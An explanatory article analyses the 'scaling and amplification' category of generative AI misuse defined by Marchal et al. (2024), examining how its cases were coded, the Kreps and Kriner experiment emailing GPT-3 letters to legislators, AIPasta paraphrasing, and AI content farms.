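# Scaling and amplification: mass-produced content as a misuse of generative AI in Marchal et al. (2024)

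## The study and what it means by scaling and amplification

Scaling and amplification is a category of generative AI misuse in which people use a model to produce text, images, audio or video in bulk, and often to help spread it or draw replies to it. Generative AI here means large models that produce new content on request, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini or the image generator Stable Diffusion. Marchal, Xu and colleagues introduced the category in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) as one of ten ways people exploit what these models can do.

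Six people at Google wrote the paper. Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online manipulation, and Rasmi Elasmar worked at Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Google also makes generative models, and the team included Google's Gemini and Bard in its search terms when it looked for misuse.

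Earlier work on the misuse of generative AI relied heavily on foresight. Experts imagined what a malicious person might do with a capable model and mapped the risks that followed. Several public databases already logged real incidents, but they covered all kinds of AI and mostly sorted events by harm. Marchal et al. (2024) wanted to know how people were actually using generative AI tools, so they sorted about 200 press reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They present this as a complement to the foresight work, which also supplied the first draft of their categories. In *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a later summary for Google DeepMind's website, Marchal and Xu (2024) added a caution that is especially relevant to bulk content. The data don't compare generative AI with older methods such as conventional content farms, and anecdotal evidence suggested to them that the older methods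 were still more common.

### Misuse and the taxonomy

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as any deliberate use of generative AI, by a person or an organisation, to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm downstream, as well as any attack on generative AI systems. Their definition builds on one that Taís Fernanda Blauth, Oskar Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter proposed in 2022. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact when nobody set out to make it do so, however bad the result.

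The definition requires only that harm be possible, so it includes conduct that breaks no law and no company's rules. Marchal et al. give generating and repurposing content at scale as an example. They say it is often neither openly malicious nor against the terms of service, but they still rate its potential for harm as significant, because large amounts of cheap synthetic material could make people sceptical of digital information in general and leave them with more to check. The definition also includes tests by researchers, which they file under a goal labelled "benevolent". Some cases of "misuse" are therefore not wrongdoing, including the one they chose to illustrate scaling and amplification.

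The taxonomy has two halves. In one, the actor compromises a system by attacking the model or its data. Examples include jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety restrictions) and poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). The paper's text gives the number of these tactics as eight, but its table lists nine. In the other half, the actor exploits a system, using it more or less as its makers intended but for harmful or questionable ends.

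The ten exploitation tactics fall into three groups. Five involve realistic depictions of people:

- impersonation, where the output acts as a real person;
- appropriated likeness, where it shows a real person in a fixed image or clip;
- sockpuppeting, the creation of invented personas or accounts;
- sexual imagery of adults without their consent;
- sexual imagery of children.

Another group contains falsification, infringement of intellectual property, and counterfeiting of a brand or style. The last group, "use of generated content", contains scaling and amplification together with targeting and personalisation.

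This last group differs from the others because nobody can recognise scaling from a single item. A moderator who looks at one fake photograph may be able to tell what it depicts and whom it copies, but to identify scaling they would have to know how many other items there were, or how the item spread.

### Two wordings

Marchal and colleagues define scaling and amplification in their table of tactics as "Automate, amplify, or scale workflows". But in the text, they describe it as using models to create high volumes of text or audio-visual content and to help with its distribution and engagement.

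The table's wording is much broader. A workflow is any series of tasks, and it need not produce content that anyone else sees. Having a model write a thousand product reviews and then posting them fits both wordings, but having a model sort through a long list of companies fits only the table's. Read literally, the table's wording would also cover most of the other exploitation tactics, since a cloned voice automates a mimic's work and a generated image automates a forger's. Marchal et al. plainly did not code their cases that way, because many impersonations and forgeries in their catalogue lack this label. They must have had some sense of volume or speed in mind, but they set no threshold for the number of items, accounts or recipients.

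Producing content in volume seems to be enough to count as scaling and amplification, with automated distribution or engagement as a further form the tactic can take. The wording in the text joins production and distribution with "and", so it could be read as requiring both. But the paper's examples include people who mass-produced low-quality articles and books for sale or advertising revenue, and nothing in those descriptions requires a model to have done the distributing.

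To illustrate that further form, Marchal and colleagues describe large networks of fake social media profiles that use language models to write posts and to converse with each other and with real users. They cite DiResta and Goldstein's *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), which provides good evidence of high-volume production but very little evidence of profiles run by a language model. DiResta and Goldstein studied 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, apparently for profit or popularity. They noticed fake-looking accounts chatting with commenters about products, but their findings concern bulk images and the people who post them.

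*Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) defines the tactic more narrowly, as the use of AI to spread falsehoods at scale, and gives election disinformation as the example. Neither of the original wordings mentions falsehood, so four hundred letters arguing for lower taxes would count even if they said nothing false about policy.

### Where the neighbouring tactics begin

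Suppose a firm wants a town council to drop a planned bus lane. Inventing a resident called Tom, with a generated photograph and biography, is sockpuppeting, which concerns who appears to be speaking. Generating a picture of an invented collision on the proposed route is falsification, which concerns what the firm has faked. Having a model rewrite the firm's plea separately for shopkeepers and for parents at the nearby school is targeting and personalisation, because it fits the output to an audience. Having the model write four hundred letters to the council is scaling.

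The firm combines these tactics because four hundred letters from one sender look like spam and one letter from Tom carries little weight, but letters from four hundred people like Tom look like public opinion. Marchal and colleagues expect such combinations for much the same reason. They note that large influence operations often combine sockpuppeting with scaling to build botnets, networks of fake profiles that pass for real people. In their catalogue of strategies, scaling and amplification almost always appears with another tactic, such as falsification in clickbait articles or invented personas in romance scams.

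The line is less clear in practice than in the example. Marchal et al. describe scaling in their cases together with sockpuppeting, and say that both involved synthetic social media profiles with generated pictures and descriptions. Translation is also hard to classify. They give it as an example of targeting, because a translated text suits a particular country, but translating a text into twenty languages also produces twenty texts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a later paper on AI and trust, separates scaling from targeting by the problem each creates for defenders. It treats "throughput" as a problem of quantity, in which moderators and journalists face more plausible variants than they can check. It treats customisation as a problem of fit, in which a message matches its target's language and expectations so well that the usual warning signs disappear.

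### Cases at the edge

A single fake image that millions of people see is only falsification, at least by the wording in the text, because the actor generated one item, and users and the platform's ranking system amplified it without generative AI. DiResta and Goldstein describe an apparently AI-generated image of a kitchen that drew 40 million views on Facebook in 2023, and they suspect that Facebook's recommendation algorithm drives much of the engagement with such pictures. A Page that posts dozens of these images would count as scaling and amplification, but the kitchen image alone would not.

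Someone who runs a single invented persona and writes and posts everything by hand is sockpuppeting but not scaling. If they start using a model to write for the persona, and it begins replying to every comment on a busy page, they are doing both. There is no threshold for when scaling begins, so that is a matter of judgement.

A thousand messages are harder to classify, because much depends on whether they are alike, and copying doesn't require generative AI. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, describe a 2017 case in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The US Federal Communications Commission had asked for public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. An organised campaign against the rule submitted more than 8 million comments, and a single college student who favoured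 it submitted 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to detect. Even if a model had written those seven texts, the scaling would have come from the script.

Using a model to write a thousand paraphrases of one message is the central case of the tactic, because the model supplies the volume. Researchers call this AIPasta, and they call the older method of posting identical text CopyPasta. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India about AI in political communication, distinguishes AIPasta from precision propaganda, which tailors messages to narrow audiences. An Indian influencer told the interviewers that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same caption, and that ChatGPT can phrase a message in more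 ways than a hired writer can. Operators in India still paid people to do the posting because labour was cheap. Since they used AI to vary the text but not to distribute it, their practice is another reason not to require both halves of the definition.

It is much less clear whether paraphrase persuades better than plain copying. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 reword repeated messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. The rewording increased vocabulary diversity by 44% and reduced similarity of meaning by about 7%. They then showed 1,200 participants the paraphrases, the identical messages or unrelated control posts. Neither kind of repetition made participants overall significantly more likely to believe the claims.

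The paraphrases did make participants think that more people agreed with the campaign's broad story. The estimated effect against the control posts was 1.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 3.21. For identical messages it was 1.20, with an interval that included zero. The direct comparison between paraphrased and identical messages gave a difference of 0.53, with an interval from −0.96 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference, although Daepp and colleagues cite the experiment as if paraphrasing had worked better. The evidence that paraphrasing helps messages evade detection is firmer, since the detectors of AI-written text that Dash and colleagues tried failed to recognise the paraphrases.

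If each of the thousand messages is tailored to its reader and not just reworded, the case also counts as targeting and personalisation. Marchal and colleagues apply both categories to phishing campaigns that send tailored messages in bulk.

Marchal et al. (2024) also include cyberattacks, in which actors used AI to automate research on which organisations to attack and where those organisations were weak. Nobody publishes anything at this stage, and there is no audience to engage. Only the five words in the table are broad enough to cover this research, and it fits poorly under the heading "use of generated content". It is also the only strategy in the catalogue for which scaling and amplification is the sole tactic listed, so the wider wording did affect the coding. These cases have little in common with spam or propaganda except that AI did a large amount of work, and a reader interested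 in mass-produced content would do well to set them aside.

### The letters to state legislators

Marchal and colleagues' example in the table is a headline about researchers who used GPT-3 to email state legislators en masse. The researchers, Kreps and Kriner, ran the experiment in 2020 but published it in *New Media & Society* in March 2023, which is why a test of a 2020 model appears in a study of misuse reported in 2023 and early 2024.

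The researchers picked six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Undergraduates wrote advocacy letters from the left and from the right. According to Cornell's announcement of the results, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve of these letters as training material, one for each side of each issue, and had it produce 100 letters for each, or 1,200 altogether. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes how the team sent the letters. The team made up senders for the AI letters by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. They telephoned about 30 legislators' offices beforehand to ask how much email arrived in a week, so they could find a pace that would not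 trip spam filters. A program then sent the messages every other day, 32,398 in all, to roughly 7,200 legislators.

GPT-3 wrote the text, and an ordinary Python script sent it. The case counts as scaling and amplification because of the volume of content, and the invented constituents would also make it sockpuppeting.

Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure credibility, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, a statistically significant gap of 1.9 percentage points. If half the letters were of each kind, the AI letters got about 300 fewer replies, out of more than 5,000 replies in total. The two rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though not significantly so, and about four points worse on policing,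 reproductive rights and taxes.

Some letters contained errors that showed a machine had written them. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. GPT-3 also had difficulty keeping a consistent ideological position, especially when it argued the conservative side on guns. Brookings published the researchers' observation that a person has to read the letters to catch such errors, which defeats the purpose of automating the work. This limited scaling in 2020, but the limit depended on how often the model made errors, and the researchers expected errors to become rarer.

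After the researchers disclosed the experiment, several legislators described other warning signs, which had little to do with machine errors. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, some ignored any email that did not identify its author as a local constituent, and some knew their districts well enough to distrust an unfamiliar name. One, from a less affluent district, said that people there "write like they talk" and that the AI letters were too formal. The same article prints the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3, but reverses the attributions in Kreps and Kriner's own account, which is presumably correct.

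Kreps and Kriner's experiment compared machine-written letters with letters that students wrote for the study. Both imitated letters from constituents, and the machine's did nearly as well as the students'. The researchers sent the letters to legislators all over the country, so an office that screened for local detail would probably have thrown out both kinds. The former congressman who wrote the article concluded that it was now virtually impossible to tell fake sentiment from heartfelt sentiment, but the experiment cannot support that because it included no heartfelt letters.

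Replies are also only a rough measure of whether legislators believed the letters. More than four in five of the human letters went unanswered, so silence is weak evidence of suspicion. An answer doesn't prove that the letter convinced anyone, either. A simple count of replies would make the letter from Rebecca Johnson look like a success for GPT-3, but according to Gothamist, the legislator who answered it wondered about the name while agreeing about the Second Amendment and asking for a meeting.

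The experiment shows that a cheap method of misuse was available in 2020 and that legislative offices had no reliable defence against it. It cannot show that anyone with bad intentions was using the method, and it did not test the effect of sending a legislator a large number of emails. Each legislator received four or five on average, spread over several issues, which is far too few to change anyone's sense of what voters in a district wanted. The experiment also did not measure legislators' votes or positions.

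In 2025, an opposition campaign sent more than 20,000 comments to Southern California's air quality agency through a platform that advertises AI-written advocacy letters. The agency's board voted seven to five to reject the proposed limits on gas appliances. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes, despite its headline, that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Of the five supposed senders who answered the agency's enquiries, three knew nothing about the letters.

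## How the reports were coded and what the counts show

Marchal and colleagues drew a first list of tactics from academic papers and grey literature (reports from outside academic journals) on malicious uses of generative AI. They then collected press reports of misuse and kept revising the list as they read. Categories revised this way tend to fit the cases well, but the count for each tactic depends on where the coders drew its boundary at each stage. Marchal and colleagues do not say whether they rechecked earlier reports after changing a category.

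### From press reports to 191 cases

The team collected reports with a proprietary social listening tool, software that gathers material from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. Team members also searched by hand for articles published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024 in reputable news sources and blogs. Outsiders could repeat the manual search but not the one made with the proprietary tool, and the paper does not give the number of cases from each.

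The keywords for the manual search may have favoured some tactics. The search combined model names and terms such as "deepfake" with words such as "abuse", "victim" and "fake". "Deepfake" leads directly to stories about imitations of real people. The list has no comparable term for mass-produced content, such as "spam", "bot" or "bulk", although the general term "content" would catch a story about a content farm.

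The team then removed duplicates and anything out of scope, which left 191 cases. Removing duplicates makes a large difference with press data. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public repository of harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 distinct incidents, about four reports for each. A count of reports would mostly measure how often the press repeated a story. A single report may also cover several incidents. Marchal et al. describe each report as documenting "one or more proof points" of misuse, but they don't explain how they divided a report that covered more than one incident.

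Two of the authors independently read every report, noted the tactics in it, and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Where a report allowed it, the team also recorded who was responsible, whom or what they had targeted, and what they wanted. Marchal and colleagues call their reading of motives "an educated guess" from context. They accept that an actor may have several goals, but they recorded only the one they believed was primary. Someone who publishes invented political stories for advertising revenue therefore has to be recorded under either profit or opinion manipulation.

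### Agreement between the coders

The paper does not report how often the two coders agreed before they discussed the cases. Discussion produced a single answer for each case, so the final codes don't show how many cases were difficult. Another pair of coders would probably reach a similar count for scaling and amplification if the first pair had nearly always marked it in the same cases, but might reach a very different count if the first pair had often disagreed.

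This matters less for a tactic like sexual imagery of children, which coders can usually recognise from the description. Scaling has no set threshold and usually accompanies another tactic, so a coder could sensibly label a network of fake profiles as sockpuppeting alone.

Other teams have measured how closely their coders agree. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors tagged the same five incidents and calculated the Jaccard index for each one. For two coders, this is the number of tags both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder marks a case as sockpuppeting and scaling, and the other marks only sockpuppeting, the index is 0.5. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, used Anthropic's Claude models as coders and gave them written codebooks. The researchers checked the main model against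 a human coder on 100 incidents and had a second model re-code samples independently. Such checks show how much the labels depend on who assigned them, although two coders can agree and both be wrong.

### The 13% figure

Marchal et al. write that scaling and amplification accounts for 13% "of reported cases", and falsification for 12%. Their table of tactics by goal doesn't support describing these figures as shares of cases. It contains 249 tactic codings for the 191 cases, since one case can show several tactics. Scaling has 34 of the codings, or 13.7%, and falsification has 29, or 11.6%. These percentages and those below are calculated from the paper's published tables. The 13.7% rounds to 14%, not the reported 13%, but the difference is trivial.

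The coders recorded the tactic 34 times, so they found it in at most 17.8% of the 191 cases. The share is lower if they recorded it more than once for the same case.

The study's other percentages are also shares of codings. Marchal and colleagues give opinion manipulation as the goal in 27% of all reported cases, which matches 66 of 249 codings (26.5%). Their figures of 21% for profit and 18% for fraud match 51 and 45 codings. They also write that "nearly 9 out of 10 documented cases" exploit a model's capabilities instead of attacking the model, which matches 219 codings. Marchal and Xu were more careful in their later summary, where they describe the figures as relative frequencies in the caption to the chart of tactics.

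Dividing by 191 corrects the mistake for the tactics but not for the goals, because each case has one goal, which is counted once for every tactic the case involved. A goal therefore looks more common if the people pursuing it used many tactics at once. The 66 codings for opinion manipulation could come from as many as 66 cases, with one tactic each, or as few as 20, since 20 of the codings are for impersonation and a case should receive that label only once. The share of cases that aimed to manipulate opinion could be anything from about 10% to about 35%.

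Scaling has the second most codings, with 34. Impersonation is far ahead with 55, and sockpuppeting (31) and falsification (29) are close behind scaling. Two of the scaling codings are for cyberattacks, which have little to do with mass-produced content, and two are for research. Without those four, scaling would have 30. Sockpuppeting and falsification also have two research codings each, and would have 29 and 27 without them. If the coders had decided a few cases differently, any of these three could have ranked second.

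### Goals and media

The breakdown by goal is more informative than the overall rank. The table shows the goals for which the coders recorded scaling and amplification at least once.

| Goal | Scaling codings | All codings for the goal | Most frequent tactic for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 14 | 51 | Scaling (14) |
| Fraud | 7 | 45 | Impersonation (22) |
| Opinion manipulation | 5 | 66 | Impersonation (20) |
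| Research | 2 | 37 | Prompt injection (11) |
| Reach | 2 | 9 | Infringement of intellectual property (3) |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | Scaling (2) |
| Extremism | 1 | 4 | Sockpuppeting (3) |
| Hate | 1 | 2 | Scaling and falsification (1 each) |
| All goals, including those without scaling | 34 | 249 | Impersonation (55) |

Profit and fraud account for 21 of the 34 codings, so most of the scaling in this sample was done for money. Scaling is the most frequent tactic for profit, ahead of non-consensual sexual imagery of adults, which has 11 codings. For opinion manipulation it ranks fifth, behind impersonation, falsification, sockpuppeting and appropriated likeness, which are each at least twice as frequent.

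The difference between 14 of 51 codings and 5 of 66 is too large for one or two disputed labels to explain, but it could still understate how much political actors used bulk content. The coders had to choose one goal for each case, and Marchal et al. note that state-sponsored actors also use content farms to flood the public with false or misleading information. The boundary with sockpuppeting may matter even more. The paper's example of sockpuppeting is a headline about an "army of fake social media accounts" that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. That also sounds like scaling, but the tables don't show whether the coders gave the case both labels. Opinion manipulation has 12 sockpuppeting codings, and if a few more of those had also counted as scaling, the political share of scaling would have been noticeably larger.

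A separate table links each tactic to the media that people generated. Scaling has 44 links, of which 24 are to text, 15 to images, 4 to audio and 1 to video. There are more links than codings because one case can involve several media. For example, a fake profile with a generated portrait and biography adds one link to images and one to text.

Scaling and amplification has more links to text than any other tactic. Impersonation, by contrast, has 28 links to audio, 21 to video and only 3 to text. In 2023, text was cheap to generate in bulk, while convincing video was slow and expensive to make, so the single link between scaling and video may reflect the date of the study more than the nature of the tactic. Marchal and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot and expect new patterns of misuse as models handle more kinds of media.

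### Cases and volume

The study counts each case once, however much content it involves. Kreps and Kriner's mass emailing of state legislators is one case, and a single phone call in a cloned voice would be one too. A content farm could therefore increase its output a hundredfold without changing the study's figures. For most tactics this is an ordinary weakness of incident counts, but for scaling it is fundamental, because the number of items defines the tactic.

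When it covered the paper, 404 Media, a technology news site whose articles were among the study's sources, wrote that a study of press reports was probably right about the general direction but did "not come close to capturing the scale" of what was happening. One of its own stories was about a single person who had generated 53,190 sexual images of celebrities without their consent and made money from such images on Patreon. The same problem applies to spam and fake articles. The site also pointed out that reporters don't write a new story for each image or each person who makes them, because they would have no time for anything else. Press counts will therefore tend to level off once a kind of misuse is familiar, even if the misuse keeps growing.

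Marchal et al. acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the press often prefers sensational incidents, that covert operations and hard-to-detect uses of AI may be missing, and that less noticeable harms may get less coverage. They suggest that imitations of real people may be so prominent in their data partly because such cases attract more attention. 404 Media disagreed about the sensational cases, and considers sexual imagery underreported despite the coverage, since many publications are reluctant to write about pornography.

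Both could be right, because the press can miss most cases of every tactic. The share of each tactic depends on which ones the press misses most, and press data alone cannot settle that. I would guess that scaling is seriously undercounted, because mass-produced articles seldom have an identifiable victim and the press can't report on networks of fake accounts that go unnoticed. This is an argument about likely bias, and it can't be used to calculate a corrected percentage. The subtitle of a workshop version of the paper, "Insights from Media Data", describes the evidence better than the full version's "Insights from Real-World Data".

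Without a comparison with older methods, the counts also can't show that generative AI increased the total amount of bulk content. Even in a well-documented case, it may be unclear how much of the content came from a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who repeatedly added AI to their existing workflows, and the February 2026 edition notes that they typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

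### Later counts from incident databases

Researchers have since counted misuse in larger collections of incidents, but they sorted it by harm, cause or theme. None of the counts below has a category for bulk production, so they are more useful for checking the broader findings of Marchal et al. (2024) than its figure for scaling.

The closest study in method is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University. They took 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. Two of them trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team identified malicious use in 198 incidents, or 40%, which made it the most common cause of harm. Their collection includes accidents, such as lawyers filing citations invented by a chatbot, so this percentage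 is not comparable with any in the earlier study. The malicious incidents look similar to those in the earlier study, though, as most involved deepfakes, often used to impersonate someone. Li and colleagues state that their totals exceed the number of incidents because one incident can have several codes.

Li et al. added one harm that they had not found in earlier taxonomies, "overburdening ecosystems", where AI-generated material pollutes a space meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission portals after a flood of poor AI-generated stories. This harm is close to scaling, but it describes the effect on the people who have to sort the material, and it applies even if each sender submitted only one story. Li et al. also note that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually is unlikely to appear in them, which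 is a particular problem for bulk content.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database. It attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents with malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, but that the researchers had not yet fully validated the classification. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the general rise in incidents partly reflects closer press attention.

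Atherton also publishes regular summaries of new entries. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 22 scams that used synthetic media and 16 cases of political misinformation or influence among the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026. Among the 148 added from May to July, Atherton counted 27 scams and 25 political cases. Marchal et al. (2024) coded opinion manipulation more often than fraud, so these figures might suggest a shift towards fraud.

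They are weak evidence for one, because the mix depends heavily on where the editors looked. Atherton became interested in AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through local coverage. Of the 25 political incidents in the later batch, 14 concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often harms occurred. The database also has the same problem with volume as the 2024 study, since a scam network that reportedly used 15,500 web domains has a single entry. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, avoids part of the difficulty by studying press attention itself. It sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent.

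### Experts and company records

Scaling is more prominent in interviews with people who deal with abuse on online platforms than in the press counts. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. They concluded that generative AI dramatically increases the scale and speed of attacks. These experts may see activity that never reaches the press, but interviews can't show how often it happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

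AI companies have records that could help fill this gap, but most of what they publish doesn't. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It doesn't break this total down by type of misuse, and the total includes accounts banned for breaking other rules, such as those on where its services are available. The figure therefore can't be compared with the study's 191 cases, though it does show that a company may see a lot of activity that journalists don't report.

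The companies' detailed case studies are selective in another way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents the most notable and novel cases, which it warns "aren't typical misuse". According to the radio station WDBO, the company outlined nine influence cases in which groups had created hundreds of social media accounts. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but networks, like cases, can be any size.

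One clear advantage of company records for studying this tactic is that they can show someone asking for content in bulk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who often requested a specific number of short comments in a colloquial tone. A journalist who found the comments online would have to guess whether a model had written them and how many others existed. OpenAI could see the requests, but only those made to its own models, and its February report noted that an influence operator may use more than one model.

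## Bulk content for profit: content farms, spam and scams

The people in the study who mass-produced content mostly wanted to make money. Marchal and colleagues list seven ways to turn such content into revenue or web traffic, and the table shows which other tactic each one involves.

| Goal | What the actor does | Tactic combined with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Publishes fake clickbait articles for advertising revenue | Falsification |
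| Profit | Recycles other people's work, adding text and voiceovers | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Profit | Runs botnets that perform revenue-earning actions | Sockpuppeting |
| Reach | Publishes bogus news to lift a website in search results | Falsification |
| Fraud | Sends targeted phishing messages in bulk | Targeting and personalisation |
| Fraud | Runs romance scams with invented personas | Sockpuppeting |
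| Fraud | Makes sexual images from public photos for blackmail | Non-consensual sexual imagery |

The study uses "content farming" to cover clickbait, recycled work and bogus news. Those responsible were mostly private individuals, along with some small companies. They produced low-quality articles, books and product advertisements for sites such as Amazon and Etsy. As examples, the study cites a 2023 report on "newsbots" by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and a press story about AI-generated travel guidebooks. The study cites the guidebook story under profit rather than fraud, although the headline calls the sellers "travel scammers" and buyers who received machine-written filler might agree. Similar books were still on sale in June 2025, when Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Amazon was selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies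 for children.

Some commercial uses appear elsewhere in the catalogue. Using a crowd of invented customers to make a product look popular counts as scaling, but Marchal and colleagues file it under opinion manipulation. They file product reviews by invented people under profit and label them only as sockpuppeting, not scaling, although the two practices look similar.

The fraud strategies combine scaling with another tactic used to deceive victims, so that criminals can target more people. Phishing messages try to get people to click a harmful link or hand over information such as a password. The study's example is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. Blackmailers once had to obtain real images of the victim, but they can now use an image generator to make them from ordinary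 photographs, so anyone with a public profile is a possible target.

### The economics of a low success rate

Bulk publishing can make money even if almost every item fails. If an article costs *c* to produce, has a chance *p* of finding a large audience, and earns *v* in advertising revenue when it does, publishing is profitable when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. The break-even success rate is therefore *c* / *v*.

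Suppose a freelance writer charges $20 for an article and a successful article earns $100. The publisher needs at least one article in five to succeed to break even. If a language model writes the article for two cents, one in 5,000 is enough. If one AI article in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 of them cost $200 and earn $1,000, for a profit of $800. Even if the freelancer's articles succeed a hundred times as often, 10,000 of them cost $200,000 and earn only $100,000, for a loss of $100,000.

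If many publishers flood the same search results this way, each article's chance of finding readers falls, and it can fall as far as the new break-even rate. Readers would then see far more filler, but no publisher would get rich from it.

An advertising page earns money as soon as a reader opens it, but a scammer has the further cost of talking to the people who reply, usually a necessary step and sometimes one that takes weeks. Let *c* be the cost of sending one message, *r* the share of recipients who reply, *h* the cost of handling one reply, *s* the share of repliers who pay, and *v* the amount each of them pays. Sending a message is worthwhile when *r* × (*s* × *v* − *h*) is greater than *c*.

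Suppose, again for illustration, that a message costs one cent, one recipient in 1,000 replies, one replier in 100 pays $2,000, and each reply costs $50 in labour to handle. A million messages cost $10,000 and bring 1,000 replies. The scammers spend $50,000 on the conversations and take $20,000 from ten victims, so they would lose money even if the messages were free. If a model cut the cost of each conversation to $5, the same campaign would make $5,000 in profit. For a scam like this, automating the first message matters much less than automating the conversation or quickly dropping people who are unlikely to pay.

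### Content farms since 2023

Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes how NewsGuard's analysts first counted AI-written news sites. They used search engines and a media monitoring platform to find phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then ran a text classifier on the sites they found. In April 2023 they identified 49 sites, in seven languages, that AI seemed to have written mostly or entirely.

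By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" and was finding another 300 to 500 a month. It counts a site as one if AI produces a substantial portion of the content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and its presentation would lead an average reader to assume that people wrote it. Software from Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors, now finds candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives.

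The increase from 49 to 3,006 sites is partly real growth and partly better detection. Searching for chatbot phrases finds only publishers careless enough to leave in a line such as an error message, so it probably missed any farm that cleaned up its articles in 2023. The new detector doesn't rely on these phrases, which may explain some of the recent acceleration. At the current rate, NewsGuard would add more sites in one year than it found in the previous three.

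The definition is also unsettled. NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), lists a fourth criterion, strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. NewsGuard updated the tracker five days after announcing the three criteria, and the tracker and the announcement give the same total. A farm whose editors corrected the model's mistakes could meet the first three criteria but fail the fourth.

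NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers and Pangram sells the detector, so both benefit from a large and growing number, which makes an independent count desirable. The only one available suggests that NewsGuard's total is too low. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of more than 25 sites each. Many of the sites' articles are translations or paraphrases of real journalism. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to how many people are involved, and it doesn't measure readership. Not all of the sites in NewsGuard's total exist for profit, since NewsGuard links 358 of them to a pro-Russian influence operation.

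*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, examines a larger operator, Brown Brothers Media. The company bought established online publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. Former insiders said that it had dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. The reporters also found plagiarism and invented authors with fraudulent credentials. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders can't easily check.

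Buying a publication costs more than registering a new web address, but presumably gives each article a better chance of appearing in Google. In terms of the example above, the company paid a higher fixed cost for a higher *p*. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. Its publications often appeared at the very top of Google News' personalised "For You" tab, with many slight variations on the same story.

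The company began deleting large amounts of content when the reporters asked questions. Google gave the reporters a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action at first, but this appeared to change after the investigation came out on 17 September 2026. By the end of the month the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, as Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). The timing suggests that publicity had more effect than Google's routine checks, which had let the articles through.

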